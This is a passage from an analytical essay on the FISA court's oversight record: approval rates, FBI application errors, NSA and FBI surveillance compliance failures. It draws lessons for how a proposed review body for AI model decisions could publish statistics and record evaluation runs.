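The figures support only half of the reply. Walton wrote in 2013 that "many applications" were altered before final submission "or even withheld." The later reports clearly show alterations, but few withdrawals. The Administrative Office counted no full denials in 2024 and three in surveillance and search cases in 2025, and those numbers include any drafts abandoned after a judge's warning. There may be more withdrawals, since the counts exclude drafts that an agency drops after a skeptical phone call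 but before anyone has told it the judge's view. Judging by the published figures, though, the court seems to rarely stop surveillance and mostly change it instead.

Walton had also given Congress the first estimate of how often changes happened. From July through September 2013, court inquiry or action led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters. He counted changes to the information the government supplied as well as to the orders, a broader measure than the one the Administrative Office adopted later. For all of 2013, the Justice Department had reported modifications in only 34 of 1,588 surveillance applications, or 2 percent. Walton believed the three months were typical of the court's history, but the court had only just begun counting, so he had no earlier figures for comparison. He also acknowledged that deciding which changes were substantial could be "a judgment call."

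Vladeck told the technology magazine CIO that the number was "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was pushing back on. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that critics could read the same letter as a sign that the court and the government were working too closely together, since Walton described court staff meeting government lawyers as often as two or three times a week.

Vladeck's objection is a good one, and the later reports only partly answer it, because they define a modification but don't break the total down by kind. If most of the 82 modifications in 2025 added a reporting duty, the court let the government do nearly everything it asked, but if most of them halved the length of the surveillance, the judges were imposing real limits. Still, the court changed or partly refused more than a third of surveillance and search applications in 2025, which is strong evidence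 that judges read the applications and against the crudest form of the charge, that they sign whatever they receive.

The rate of changes also depends on how well government lawyers write their drafts, so a higher rate does not always mean a better court. In the invented example, if the lawyers grew careless and left obvious gaps in their drafts, judges would modify more orders and the court would look tougher without having changed. If the lawyers instead learned exactly what each judge wanted, judges would modify fewer orders and the court would look weaker, even though it was having its greatest effect.

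### What an approval rate cannot reveal

Suppose that 89 of the 890 applications approved in the hypothetical example contain a false statement that nobody at the court noticed. The denial rate would still be 1 percent, and the share of drafts the court affected would still be 31 percent. Both figures measure how judges responded to the government's claims, so they can't show whether those claims were true. A judge may shorten an order and require monthly reports without discovering that the reason for the surveillance is wrong. To find such errors, someone has to compare the application with the evidence behind it, as the Justice Department's inspectors later did with a sample of FBI files.

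The published figures also don't show how often the court refused to let the FBI watch someone who turned out to be a spy, or how often agents dropped a sound case because they expected a judge to refuse.

The approval statistics also don't show how much depends on each ruling. ODNI counted 278 orders based on probable cause in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets. It counts each renewal as a separate order, and one order can cover several people. That year the court issued three orders under Section 702, a program under which the government had an estimated 349,823 targets. One of the three was a denial, and the resulting denial rate of 33 percent makes the ruling sound more severe than it was. The judge had found the government's proposed rules generally lawful but wanted them to state more explicitly a stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the rules,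 and the court approved the new version seven weeks later.

### What an AI review body would have to publish

A body that reviewed secret AI decisions would face the same suspicion as the FISC, and its approval rate would do as little to settle it. The public could judge the body only if it published, at a minimum, how many drafts agencies or developers withdrew, what conditions it added, how often it reversed a decision, how long its reviews took, and how many errors came to light later.

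The AI body should count drafts from the first version submitted, whatever the reason for withdrawing it. The Administrative Office counts a withdrawal only if the court has already signaled a refusal, so an agency could keep its record clean by withdrawing sooner. The AI body should also record who withdrew, because an agency that abandons a plan to block a model has probably met resistance, while a developer that gives up on a request for clearance may have run out of time.

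Conditions need to be sorted by what they do, because a single total for "modified" would combine conditions with very different effects. Requiring a developer to report incidents every month is mild, but limiting a model to a few hundred vetted customers could destroy most of its commercial value.

The body should report its reversals of decisions to block a model's release separately from its reversals of decisions to allow one, since developers will usually contest only the blocks. A body could overturn one decision in five and appear rigorous without ever reversing a decision to allow a release. It should also publish how often a higher court reversed its rulings.

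Delay matters more for AI than for most wiretaps, because a developer can lose its lead over competitors while it waits. Some developers will accept a bad condition to get an answer, and if the body is slow enough, this could happen many times without the body ever testing whether the agency was right. Both the typical and the longest waits would be worth publishing. Very quick approvals also deserve attention, since they may mean that nobody looked closely.

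Later errors are the hardest to count and the most important. The body couldn't rely on agencies to report their own mistakes. Auditors would need to check a random sample of closed cases against the original test logs and publish the number of cases checked and errors found. Incidents after release may reveal that a model was wrongly cleared. Because the public never uses blocked models, auditors would have to retest some of them with better methods to find any that were wrongly blocked.

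Approval statistics are of little use if they are vague or secret. The U.S. Department of Justice reported the number of Americans targeted for electronic surveillance in 2025 as "between zero and 499." ODNI gave an estimate of 49 under a wider definition that also covers searches and Americans abroad, so a more exact figure was evidently safe to publish. The 2024 court report was first published with the number of Section 702 certifications submitted by the government blacked out. The court system removed the redactions in June 2025 because the executive branch no longer considered the number classified, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

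An AI body might also have very few cases. If it reviewed eight models in a year and reversed one decision, the public would learn almost nothing from the 12.5 percent reversal rate, and people in the industry might still guess which developer was involved. A short public account of each case, with the secret details removed, would be more informative.

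## What inspectors found when they checked the applications

Since 2000, the public has learned the results of three comparisons between applications to the court and what the FBI knew when it filed them. All three found errors in applications that the judges had already approved.

### The errors of 2000 and the Woods Procedures

In the 1990s the court tried to keep criminal prosecutors from using foreign intelligence wiretaps to get around the stricter standard they normally had to meet. When the FBI had both an intelligence and a criminal investigation of the same person, the court approved a "wall" between them. Someone outside the criminal case, usually a field office's chief lawyer, read the raw intercepts and passed on only what might be relevant evidence.

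In September 2000 the government disclosed false statements in about 75 applications. Nearly all of the statements concerned this wall. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) listed several kinds in a later opinion. The FBI's director had wrongly certified that a target was not under criminal investigation. Agents had concealed that they were sharing intercepts with criminal investigators and prosecutors without permission. Other agents had left out that a prosecutor had already interviewed the target. In March 2001 the government disclosed false statements in another batch of applications. These described separate intelligence and criminal squads, but all the agents worked on one squad, and the supervisor of both investigations did all the screening.

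The judges held a special meeting in November 2000, where the Justice Department explained what had gone wrong but not why. They still had no explanation in May 2002. They had decided to refuse inaccurate affidavits from agents even if the mistakes were unintentional, but this was hard to enforce because they learned of the mistakes only when the government admitted them.

The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which govern the Woods File. If an agent writes that a target flew to Vienna on March 3, the agent must put the best available record of the trip in the file, such as the airline's data rather than a colleague's memo. The agent must also search FBI databases to see whether the target has been under criminal investigation or has worked as an FBI source, two subjects on which the earlier applications had misled the court. The supervisor must go through the file before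 signing a form to vouch for it. When the FBI asks to renew the order, the agent must check the old facts again along with the new ones.

If an informant says that the target met a Russian officer, the agent has to show that the informant said so, but nobody has to confirm that the meeting took place. The informant's handler must also approve what the FBI tells the court about the informant's reliability.

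### The Carter Page applications

The most thorough check so far is *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects* (2019), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). It examined the four applications to watch Carter Page as part of a wider review of the FBI's inquiry into the 2016 Trump campaign and Russia. Inspector General Michael Horowitz's staff went through more than a million documents and held over 170 interviews. Two people refused to talk, and the office had no power to compel them.

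In August 2016, government lawyers thought the evidence against Page was too weak for a wiretap. On September 19 the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a Washington investigative firm had hired to look into Donald Trump's ties to Russia. The investigators went back to the lawyers the same day. The court approved the wiretap in October and renewed it three times in 2017, so the FBI watched Page for about eleven months. A different judge handled each application.

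Horowitz's staff found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application. The renewals repeated all seven and contained ten more, for a total of 17.

One omission concerned Page's dealings with another U.S. agency. Page had been an approved "operational contact" of that agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI cited some of the same contacts as evidence that he was a Russian agent, but did not tell the court that he had reported them to the other agency or that an employee there thought he had been candid. When the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked about Page's relationship with the agency, the case agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope," although the agency had sent the FBI the correct dates a month earlier.

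The FBI also exaggerated Steele's record. It told the court that his earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings." Steele's FBI handler said that most of it had not been corroborated and that none of it had been used in a criminal case. He would have refused to approve the sentence, but nobody showed it to him, even though the Woods Procedures required it.

The third example comes from a conversation with Page that an FBI informant recorded in October 2016. The FBI quoted remarks that seemed to support its theory, including one about an "open checkbook" from Russians for a think tank. Steele had reported that Page secretly met two powerful Russians in Moscow. Page denied meeting them in the recorded conversation, but the FBI left this out. He might have been lying, but a judge deciding whether to believe Steele would have wanted to know about the denials.

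The application had more senior readers than most. One of them, Stuart Evans of the National Security Division, suspected that Steele's client had political motives and kept asking until the government added a footnote about it. Persistent questions can improve an application when a reader has reason to be suspicious. They helped much less in the matter of the other agency, where the lawyer asked the right question but the only person who could answer it gave a wrong answer.

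Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias or another improper motive had influenced the FBI's decision to seek the wiretap. This cleared the FBI of the worst accusation against it, but gave the court more reason to worry about other applications. If a few agents had bent the rules to hurt one candidate, the judges could have treated the case as an exception. Without such a motive, the same carelessness might be present in applications about people unknown to the public.

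### How the court responded

The judges had known of some of the misstatements since July 2018, but they learned of most of them when the public did, on December 9, 2019. Eight days later the court published an unusually harsh order, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019). Rosemary Collyer, then the presiding judge, wrote that the FBI's conduct was "antithetical to the heightened duty of candor" and cast doubt on its other applications. She also noted that an FBI lawyer had apparently tried to mislead an agent about whether Page had been another agency's source. That agent swore to the last Page application. She gave the government until January 10 to explain under oath how it would make its applications accurate and complete.

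The FBI proposed new forms, checklists and training. James Boasberg, who had succeeded Collyer, appointed David Kris as amicus to assess the plan. Kris thought it insufficient. He wanted more accuracy reviews, a change in who swore to the applications, and discipline for people who misrepresented facts. In March 2020 Boasberg barred officials under disciplinary review from helping to draft applications. He also required the agent and the government lawyer to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, each application reflected all information that might reasonably call its facts or conclusions into question.

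The Justice Department conceded that it had lacked probable cause for the last two of the four Page orders, those of April and June 2017, but made no such concession about the first two. The FBI agreed to lock away what it had collected under all four while related lawsuits and investigations continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*.

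The later orders were the weaker ones. By then the FBI had interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted his reports on several critical points, but it kept relying on the reports. A renewal should give the court a chance to reconsider with better information, but the judges did not have what the FBI had learned.

### The audit of 29 applications

Horowitz next examined whether the Page case was unusual. His auditors visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 applications for surveillance of Americans, out of 3,399 that the FBI had filed in fiscal years 2015 through 2019. They compared each application only with its Woods File.

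The inspectors found problems with all 29 applications. Four files were missing, and in three of those cases the FBI could not say whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications averaged about 20 apparent errors or poorly supported facts each, and one had about 65. After the inspectors published these early results in March 2020, Boasberg wrote that none of the 29 files had served its purpose, and he ordered the government to find out how serious the problems were.

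FBI lawyers then searched the full case files and other records. By October 2020 the Justice Department had told the court of 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It considered four of the errors material, meaning they could have influenced the judge's finding of probable cause. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported in September 2021 that another 209 statements lacked proper support in the Woods File, but that the FBI later found support for them elsewhere.

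The FBI and the Justice Department had run their own reviews for years. *Summary* (Gordon, 2020), a Lawfare article, describes the results for 42 applications, only one of which was also among the 29. Reviewers found about 390 problems in 39 of them and called none material. They had warned field offices in advance and let them produce supporting evidence from anywhere, so a surprise inspection would probably have produced worse results. FBI headquarters received the reports but never analyzed them together.

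| Check | Applications | Problems | Average per application | Called material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Justice Department reviews | 42 | about 390 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Auditors' first comparison, March 2020 | 25 | about 500 | about 20 | not assessed |
| Errors reported to the court by October 2020 | 29 | 209 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Further gaps in the Woods Files | 29 | 209 | 7.2 | not assessed |

The third and fourth rows mostly list the problems from the second row, reclassified after the FBI answered the auditors' questions. The four material errors are 1.9 percent of the 209, but they were spread over three applications, so about one application in ten contained at least one.

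### Broken system or bad filing?

In the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Top Experts Analyze Inspector General's Report Finding Problems in FBI Surveillance Process* (2020), Andrew McCabe argued that a bad Woods File does not make an application false, because the missing document might be elsewhere in the case file. The point was fair, though McCabe was not a neutral observer, since he had backed the first Page application as the FBI's deputy director. The later search supported him on about half of the 418 problems in the final count, which were gaps that the FBI could fill from other records. The other half were errors.

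The government could also point out that most of its facts held up. It found 64 errors among the about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it rechecked, a rate of 2.4 percent. In its July 2020 *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020*, the U.S. government stressed that it had found only one material misstatement and one material omission in hundreds of pages of facts. Three months later, it reported two more material errors.

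Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, saw "no silver linings" in the audit. She doubted that ten errors in an application could be harmless together, even if each was harmless alone. The Justice Department said that none of the 209 errors had undermined a finding of probable cause, but the FBI now warns agents in training that many small errors can add up to an invalid order.

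The small errors were also less trivial than the FBI suggested in a July 2020 press statement, which gave misspelled words and slightly wrong dates as examples. Typing and date errors account for only 80 of the 205 errors that the department finally classed as immaterial. In 93 cases the application differed from its source in some other way, 17 facts had no support anywhere, and 15 came from a different source than the one the FBI named. In one application the FBI told the court that a target had returned from the country whose spies it was worried about. According to the document in the file, the target had been on another continent. The department called this error immaterial, which may be correct if the rest of the evidence was strong, but a judge might have wanted to make that decision.

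The government's lawyers made all of these judgments about their own side's applications, and Horowitz's auditors did not question them. FBI field offices were even more lenient. In 30 instances they told the auditors that a questionable statement was not an error, but the department's lawyers later decided that it was. One office dismissed an omission as "subjective" that those lawyers later called material.

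Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noticed that the Page applications compared well with the 29 audited applications. By his count, the first Page application had eight failures under the Woods Procedures and the last had 16, against an average of about 20 issues in the audit. The final figures weaken the comparison, because they show 418 problems in the 29 applications, or about 14 each. The Page applications were still close to average, which is strong evidence that they were not unusual, at least in their paperwork.

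The auditors chose their sample by judgment to cover a range of cases, so the results are not a valid estimate for all 3,399 applications. Still, it is hard to attribute problems in all 25 files to chance. If one file in ten had been clean and the auditors had drawn 25 at random, they would have had about a 7 percent chance of finding no clean files. The share of applications with material errors is much less certain because the estimate depends on three cases.

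The audit shows convincingly that the FBI's main check on accuracy was not working. The evidence that the court was approving surveillance without good grounds is weaker and comes mainly from the last two Page orders. Horowitz blamed poor supervision more than dishonesty. Supervisors had signed forms stating that the files supported every fact, but the auditors generally found no other evidence that anyone had checked the files.

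The FBI also gave the court an incomplete account of its repairs. After the audit, it searched for the Woods Files of more than 7,000 applications and told the court that it had accounted for all of them. At least 183 of the files had been missing or incomplete, and field offices had been reassembling them. The FBI did not give the court that number, so the judges could not tell how bad the files had been.

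### Why a Woods File cannot reveal an omission

Someone checking a Woods File starts with a sentence in the application and looks for the document that supports it. This can reveal a wrong date, a misquotation or an invented source, but it gives the checker no reason to look for facts the application omits.

In the Page case, a checker could have confirmed from the informant's recording that Page mentioned an "open checkbook," and that claim would have passed even though he denied the secret meetings in the same conversation. A checker who read the whole transcript might have noticed those denials. But Page's denial that he had ever met Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign manager, came from a different conversation in August, and nothing in the application would have led a checker to it.

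To find omissions, a reviewer has to read the case file first and then ask whether anything in it should have gone into the application. This takes much longer and requires judgment about what matters. McCabe pointed out that in a busy investigation an agent may have to decide hundreds of times whether a new fact undercuts what the court has already heard, and the answer is seldom obvious.

Mary McCord, a former head of the National Security Division, explained how an honest person can leave out important evidence. Suppose three witnesses to a crime identify the defendant and a fourth does not. A prosecutor may decide that the fourth witness's testimony is unimportant because he had a poor view, and never mention it. In criminal cases, the Justice Department's policy is to disclose such testimony anyway. McCord thought FISA applications needed the same rule, because the person who has built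 a case is badly placed to judge what might weaken it.

The 29-application audit was therefore not designed to find omissions, the kind of fault that did the most damage in the Page case. Even so, two of the four material errors identified were omissions. In one, the FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke law enforcement. In the other, it left out a statement about an informant's reliability. Nobody knows how many more omissions a full reading of the 29 case files would have revealed.

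### What has come to light since

The 29 applications all predate the reforms that followed the Page review, as the FBI pointed out. In May 2020 the Justice Department began "completeness reviews," in which its lawyers look for material facts that an application left out. The reviews covered 42 applications in the six months to February 2021. Officials told Horowitz's auditors that the reviews had already proved useful, but the 2021 audit gives no count of the omissions found.

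Other changes took effect in July 2021. Agents now normally keep the Woods Files electronically, with a separate file for each renewal. The field agent on the case usually swears to the application, instead of a headquarters official who often knew little about it. Supervisors must attest that the department's lawyers have received any information that might cast doubt on the application. Headquarters, rather than each field office's lawyers, now chooses which applications those lawyers review.

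Horowitz's office considered five of its ten recommendations settled when it published the audit. It was not satisfied with the FBI's new policy for supervisors, which still relied on a signature much as the old one had. It also wanted the FBI to consider having someone outside the investigation verify the file, and the FBI said it was studying the idea.

There is little evidence on whether accuracy has improved. The FBI's general counsel wrote in September 2021 that its leaders' messages to staff had significantly improved compliance, but he gave no error rate. The later public updates that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes are mostly about new software for preparing applications. By October 2024 the FBI had fully installed it for material classified Secret but not for Top Secret. Better software should reduce lost files and mismatched dates, but it will help less when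 an agent does not see why a fact matters. Only another audit, comparing new applications with complete case files, could show whether the reforms have worked.

### The missing test run

An agency's filing about an AI model could fail in the same way. Suppose an agency tests four times, with slightly different instructions, whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The model scores above the agency's danger threshold in three runs and well below it in the fourth. The testing team decides that the fourth run had a faulty setup, and the agency's lawyer cites only the other three when asking a court to uphold a ban.

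An AI version of the Woods File would hold the logs of the three runs, and a checker could use them to confirm every score, date and quotation in the filing. The team might be right about the fourth run, as the prosecutor in McCord's example might be right about the fourth witness. But the developer could have argued that the fourth setup was the only realistic one, and neither the judge nor the developer would know that there was anything to argue about.

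If the agency wanted to clear the model, the run with the high score would weaken its case. The developer would have little reason to look for that run, so the court would depend even more on the agency to disclose it.

AI testing is easier to record completely than an FBI investigation. Facts about a suspect are scattered across interviews, informants' reports and other agencies' files, but software can automatically number and log every test run, including those that testers abandon. If someone outside the testing team kept the log, a reviewer could use it to ask about any run missing from the agency's analysis. The agency could still exclude a run, but it would have to list the run and give its reason. The log would also have to date from the time of testing, because a file reassembled after a judge asks for it, as some Woods Files were, is much weaker evidence of what the team knew.

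A register would not show informal trials run before the official tests, which testers could use to choose the test that gives the result they expect. It also might not show that another agency holds a report contradicting the findings, as one did in Page's case. To cover these gaps, a court would need something like Boasberg's attestation, with the lead tester swearing that the filing includes all known results that might cast doubt on its conclusion.

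## What the court's own rulings reveal, and what stays unpublished

Inspectors found the errors in FBI applications by checking the applications against the FBI's own files. No outsider regularly does this for the large surveillance programs, so the FISC has mostly learned of violations there from the Justice Department. The rulings declassified so far follow a similar pattern. A program turned out to work differently from how the government had described it to the judges, the Justice Department reported this months or years late, and the court renewed its approval on new conditions.

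### The phone records

In May 2006 the court began ordering telephone companies to give the NSA their customers' calling records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The judges accepted collection on this scale because the rules allowed an analyst to look up a number only if there was a reasonable, articulable suspicion that it was linked to certain terrorist groups.

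The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers, which it automatically compared with incoming records. It told the court that the numbers on the list had met the suspicion test. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned at a briefing that this was wrong and told the court within a week. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or 11 percent, had met the test.

The NSA explained that it had interpreted the court's rule as covering only records already stored in its database. Reggie Walton, the judge in charge of the matter, wrote that this reading "strains credulity." In March 2009 he found that a critical safeguard had "never functioned effectively." The government also admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The duty of candor helps little in that situation, because a lawyer can't disclose what nobody at the agency understands.

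Walton let the collection continue but stopped the NSA from deciding for itself which numbers to look up. For about six months, the agency needed the court's approval for each one, except when a life was in immediate danger. The court lifted the restriction in early September, after the NSA had reviewed the whole system. By the end of that month, the court was demanding an explanation of new incidents in which analysts had shared results improperly. The public learned of this only in September 2013, when the government released the rulings after the Snowden leaks.

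### Internet messages

Under Section 702, the NSA takes some messages directly from the cables that carry internet traffic, a method called upstream collection. The court had understood that this would pick up individual messages to, from or mentioning a foreign target's address. In May 2011 the government disclosed that the NSA's equipment often could not separate one message from a bundle traveling together, such as the contents of an email inbox. If one message in the bundle mentioned a target, the NSA kept them all, including some that Americans had sent to each other.

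John Bates, then the court's presiding judge, wanted to know how many purely domestic messages the NSA was acquiring. The NSA reviewed a random sample of about 50,000 items by hand, and Bates concluded from the results that the number was in the tens of thousands a year. On October 3, 2011, he held that the rules for handling bundled messages violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major program.

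The government returned within 30 days with stricter rules. The NSA would separate the riskiest bundles from the rest, keep upstream data for two years instead of five, and not search it for Americans. Bates approved these rules in November, and in 2012 the NSA deleted the upstream data it had collected before they took effect. This is good evidence that a judge's conditions can change what an agency does. It probably helped that Bates had insisted on a measurement rather than an assurance.

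In October 2016, however, the government told the court that NSA analysts had violated one of the conditions, the 2011 ban on searching upstream data for Americans, much more often than it had previously reported. Officials had known of internal reviews of the problem but had not mentioned them at a hearing earlier that month. In her 2017 opinion, Rosemary Collyer attributed this to an institutional "lack of candor." The NSA could not find a reliable fix, so in the spring of 2017 it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and the court approved the smaller program.

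Bates told Congress in 2014 that government lawyers routinely volunteered damaging facts. He may have been right about the lawyers, since they did report the bundles, but they did so only after the court had been approving the collection for nearly three years.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI receives part of the Section 702 data and can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. In 2015 the court accepted rules that allowed such a search only if it was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The government later reported that agents were not following the rules. In March 2017, for instance, the FBI searched the data using more than 70,000 identifiers of people who had access to its buildings, against the advice of its lawyers.

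James Boasberg ruled in October 2018 that the FBI's procedures violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Congress had recently required agencies to keep a record of each search for an American, but the FBI's records did not distinguish these searches from others. Agents also did not have to record why they were searching. The government appealed and lost in July 2019. The FBI then agreed that agents would record a reason before reading what a search had found, and the court approved the new procedures that September. The Intercept's *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers* reproduces the opinion, which the government released in October 2019, a year after the ruling.

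A written reason did not stop the improper searches. An encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, counts more than 278,000 between 2020 and early 2022 and quotes the court's description of the violations as "persistent and widespread." Agents searched for protesters, crime victims and members of Congress. They also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The court kept approving the program. In 2024 it again found that some FBI staff were repeatedly misapplying the standard, but it approved the certification again, with reporting requirements, according to a case summary by Blakeway-Phillips (2025).

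EFF, a digital rights group, complained that the court was putting off the problem. The complaint is fair, but conditional approval is not in itself a sign of weakness. Ordinary judges who supervise prisons or police departments also prefer issuing a series of orders to closing the institution. A FISC judge who believes that a program prevents attacks has an even stronger reason to repair it. Still, an agency that expects renewal every year has less to lose by breaking the rules.

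| Practice | In use | Court learned | Public could read the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list of phone numbers | from 2006 | January 2009 | September 2013 |
| NSA collection of bundled messages | from 2008 or earlier | May 2011 | August 2013 |
| NSA searches of upstream data for Americans | after the 2011 ban | full extent from October 2016 | May 2017 |
| FBI searches on people with building access | March 2017 | by October 2018 | October 2019 |
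| FBI filtering tool | by August 2024 | by March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Similar tools at the FBI, NSA and CIA | start not public | by March 2026 | still secret in late November 2026 |

The table includes only violations that somebody reported and that the government later declassified or officials described to the press. It can't show how many violations the court never heard about.

### Evidence that the FBI changed

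The strongest evidence that the court's conditions eventually worked is the fall in FBI searches for Americans, from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025). Searches rose to 7,413 in the next reporting year, according to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), but remained 87 percent below the 2023 figure.

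The FBI and Congress also deserve some of the credit. From 2021 the FBI changed its computer systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, where before it was included by default. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In April 2024, Congress wrote much of this into the law that renewed Section 702. The law also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit those searches. But the court's published findings were one reason the FBI and Congress acted, so it's hard to separate the court's effect from theirs.

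The official assessments are favorable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members. In 2026 its staff reported that 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches complied with the rules, and described new training, changes to the FBI's systems and new penalties for violations. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), put the rate at 98.9 percent. If that rate held for all 7,413 searches, about 80 broke the rules, very few compared with 2020.

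The Justice Department's inspector general also found improvement, concluding that the FBI no longer seemed to be engaged in "widespread noncompliant querying" (Roll Call, *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702*, 2025). But the inspector general relied on reviews by the FBI and the Justice Department, and covered only one year. The inspector general therefore could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past," as CQ-Roll Call (2025) noted.

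All these figures depend on what the FBI counts as a search. The fact sheet's compliance rate covers searches for Americans that the FBI identified as such and the Justice Department then reviewed. A search that the FBI did not recognize as a search would be left out of the sample, so it would not lower the rate.

### The filtering tools

In August 2024, four months after the new law passed, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a tool for this kind of search, called the Advanced Filter Function. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), an agent could pick a case number or a "facility," such as a phone number or email account, from a menu or search bar. The agent could then review the communications of people who had been in contact with foreign targets.

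The FBI treated this as filtering existing results, but the Justice Department decided that picking a person in this way ran a new search of the raw data. The difference matters because an agent who runs a "query" for an American must give a reason and get approval, and the FBI must count the query and make it available for audit. According to the Brennan Center, the FBI did none of this for searches made with the tool. The department later told the court that it had shut the tool down in early 2025.

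The court addressed the tool in its opinion of March 18, 2025, but still approved that year's certifications. It also noted that the FBI's reforms seemed to be improving the bureau's overall compliance. When the government released the opinion that September, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) reported the improvement in its announcement but did not mention the tool. Critics could still find and use the passage about the tool because the opinion was public.

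By March 2026 the FBI had been using a second such tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar ones, according to press reports that the Brennan Center summarized. In an opinion dated March 17, the court renewed the program for another year but objected to the tools. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the agencies would have to re-engineer them. These accounts come from people describing a classified document, so important details may be missing or wrong.

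The agencies have a reasonable argument for their view. An analyst who may lawfully read all of a foreign target's messages could scroll through them and pick out those from one American, and software that does the same faster reveals nothing more. But if the tool draws on the messages of many targets, it can assemble an American's contacts with all of them, which is what the rules on searches were meant to control. One person interviewed by the Prospect proposed defining a query as any search meant to find Americans' information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved." That would remove most of the incentive to call searches something else.

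If the Justice Department did approve the second FBI tool, this episode is more worrying than the earlier ones. In 2009 and 2024, the department's lawyers found and reported an agency's mistake. They would have had no reason to report a practice they thought was lawful. How the judge came to examine the second tool is not public.

The tools also make the favorable statistics less reliable. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that because the government had not tracked or audited searches made with the first tool, nobody knows how many there were or how many broke the rules. She is right that the totals are incomplete, but that doesn't mean the improvement was an illusion. About 50,000 searches made with the first tool would have had to go uncounted in 2024 to cancel the reported drop. The number may have been a few hundred, but the FBI kept no records that could show the actual number.

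Legislators who defended the program depended on the same records. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told the Prospect that 50 reforms had "a very substantial positive effect." According to Demand Progress, a group that wants a warrant requirement, he had also argued that he would know of any abuse by President Trump "pretty much in real time." But the FBI was not tracking some searches, so Himes could not have known about them.

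### What "relevant" meant

In some rulings, what the court permitted is more damaging than the violations it described. The phone records program rested on Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the court for records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Most readers would have taken this to mean records about a suspect or the suspect's contacts. The government argued that all Americans' calling records, taken together, were relevant. It said investigators could find unknown terrorists only by tracing connections through the whole collection, and could not tell in advance which calls would matter.

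The court had accepted a similar argument about internet records in a secret 2004 ruling, and in 2006 it applied that argument to phone records. The 2006 order did not explain why the records were relevant. A FISC judge first set out the full reasoning for the phone program in August 2013, two months after the public learned of it. By then judges had been renewing the orders about every 90 days for seven years.

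The federal appeals court that ruled against the program in 2015 found that the government's reading put almost no limit on what counted as "relevant". Congress had not clearly approved that reading, since many members who voted to renew Section 215 had not known about it. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had read the secret documents as a member of the Intelligence Committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had interpreted the act, but classification rules barred him from saying what the interpretation was.

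Very little of the court's legal reasoning was public at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions* described it as "a secret body of common law." A later post by the same group, *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results*, listed only three times that opinions of the FISC or the Court of Review had become public. *Surveillance Court's Opinions Must Remain Secret, Feds Say* reported that the government also fought a lawsuit over a ruling that some surveillance had been "unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment." The ruling was Bates's 2011 opinion, which the government released in August 2013.

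In February 2013, four senators asked the court to write summaries of its opinions that separated the law from the secret facts. The court replied that there were "serious obstacles," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FISA Court Says It Cannot Easily Summarize Opinions*. The objection has some merit, because whether a search is reasonable depends on what the agency does, which is often secret. But by the end of the year the government had published long opinions with passages blacked out, and readers could follow most of the reasoning.

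### A duty with a weak deadline

In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and required the Director of National Intelligence to review, in consultation with the Attorney General, every FISC or Court of Review opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law. Under Title 50, the director must make each of these opinions public "to the greatest extent practicable," with redactions if necessary. The director can withhold an entire opinion to protect national security, but must then publish an unclassified summary written by the Attorney General.

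The law had no deadline until 2024, when Congress gave the director 180 days to complete the review. But the 180 days run from the start of the review, not from the court's ruling, and the statute doesn't say when the review must start. An official who wanted more time could argue that the review had started late.

The government also maintains that the duty does not apply to opinions written before the 2015 law. In a case described in *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*, a judge did not decide that point, but he held that EFF could not use the 2015 law in a public-records lawsuit and let the government withhold six older opinions in full.

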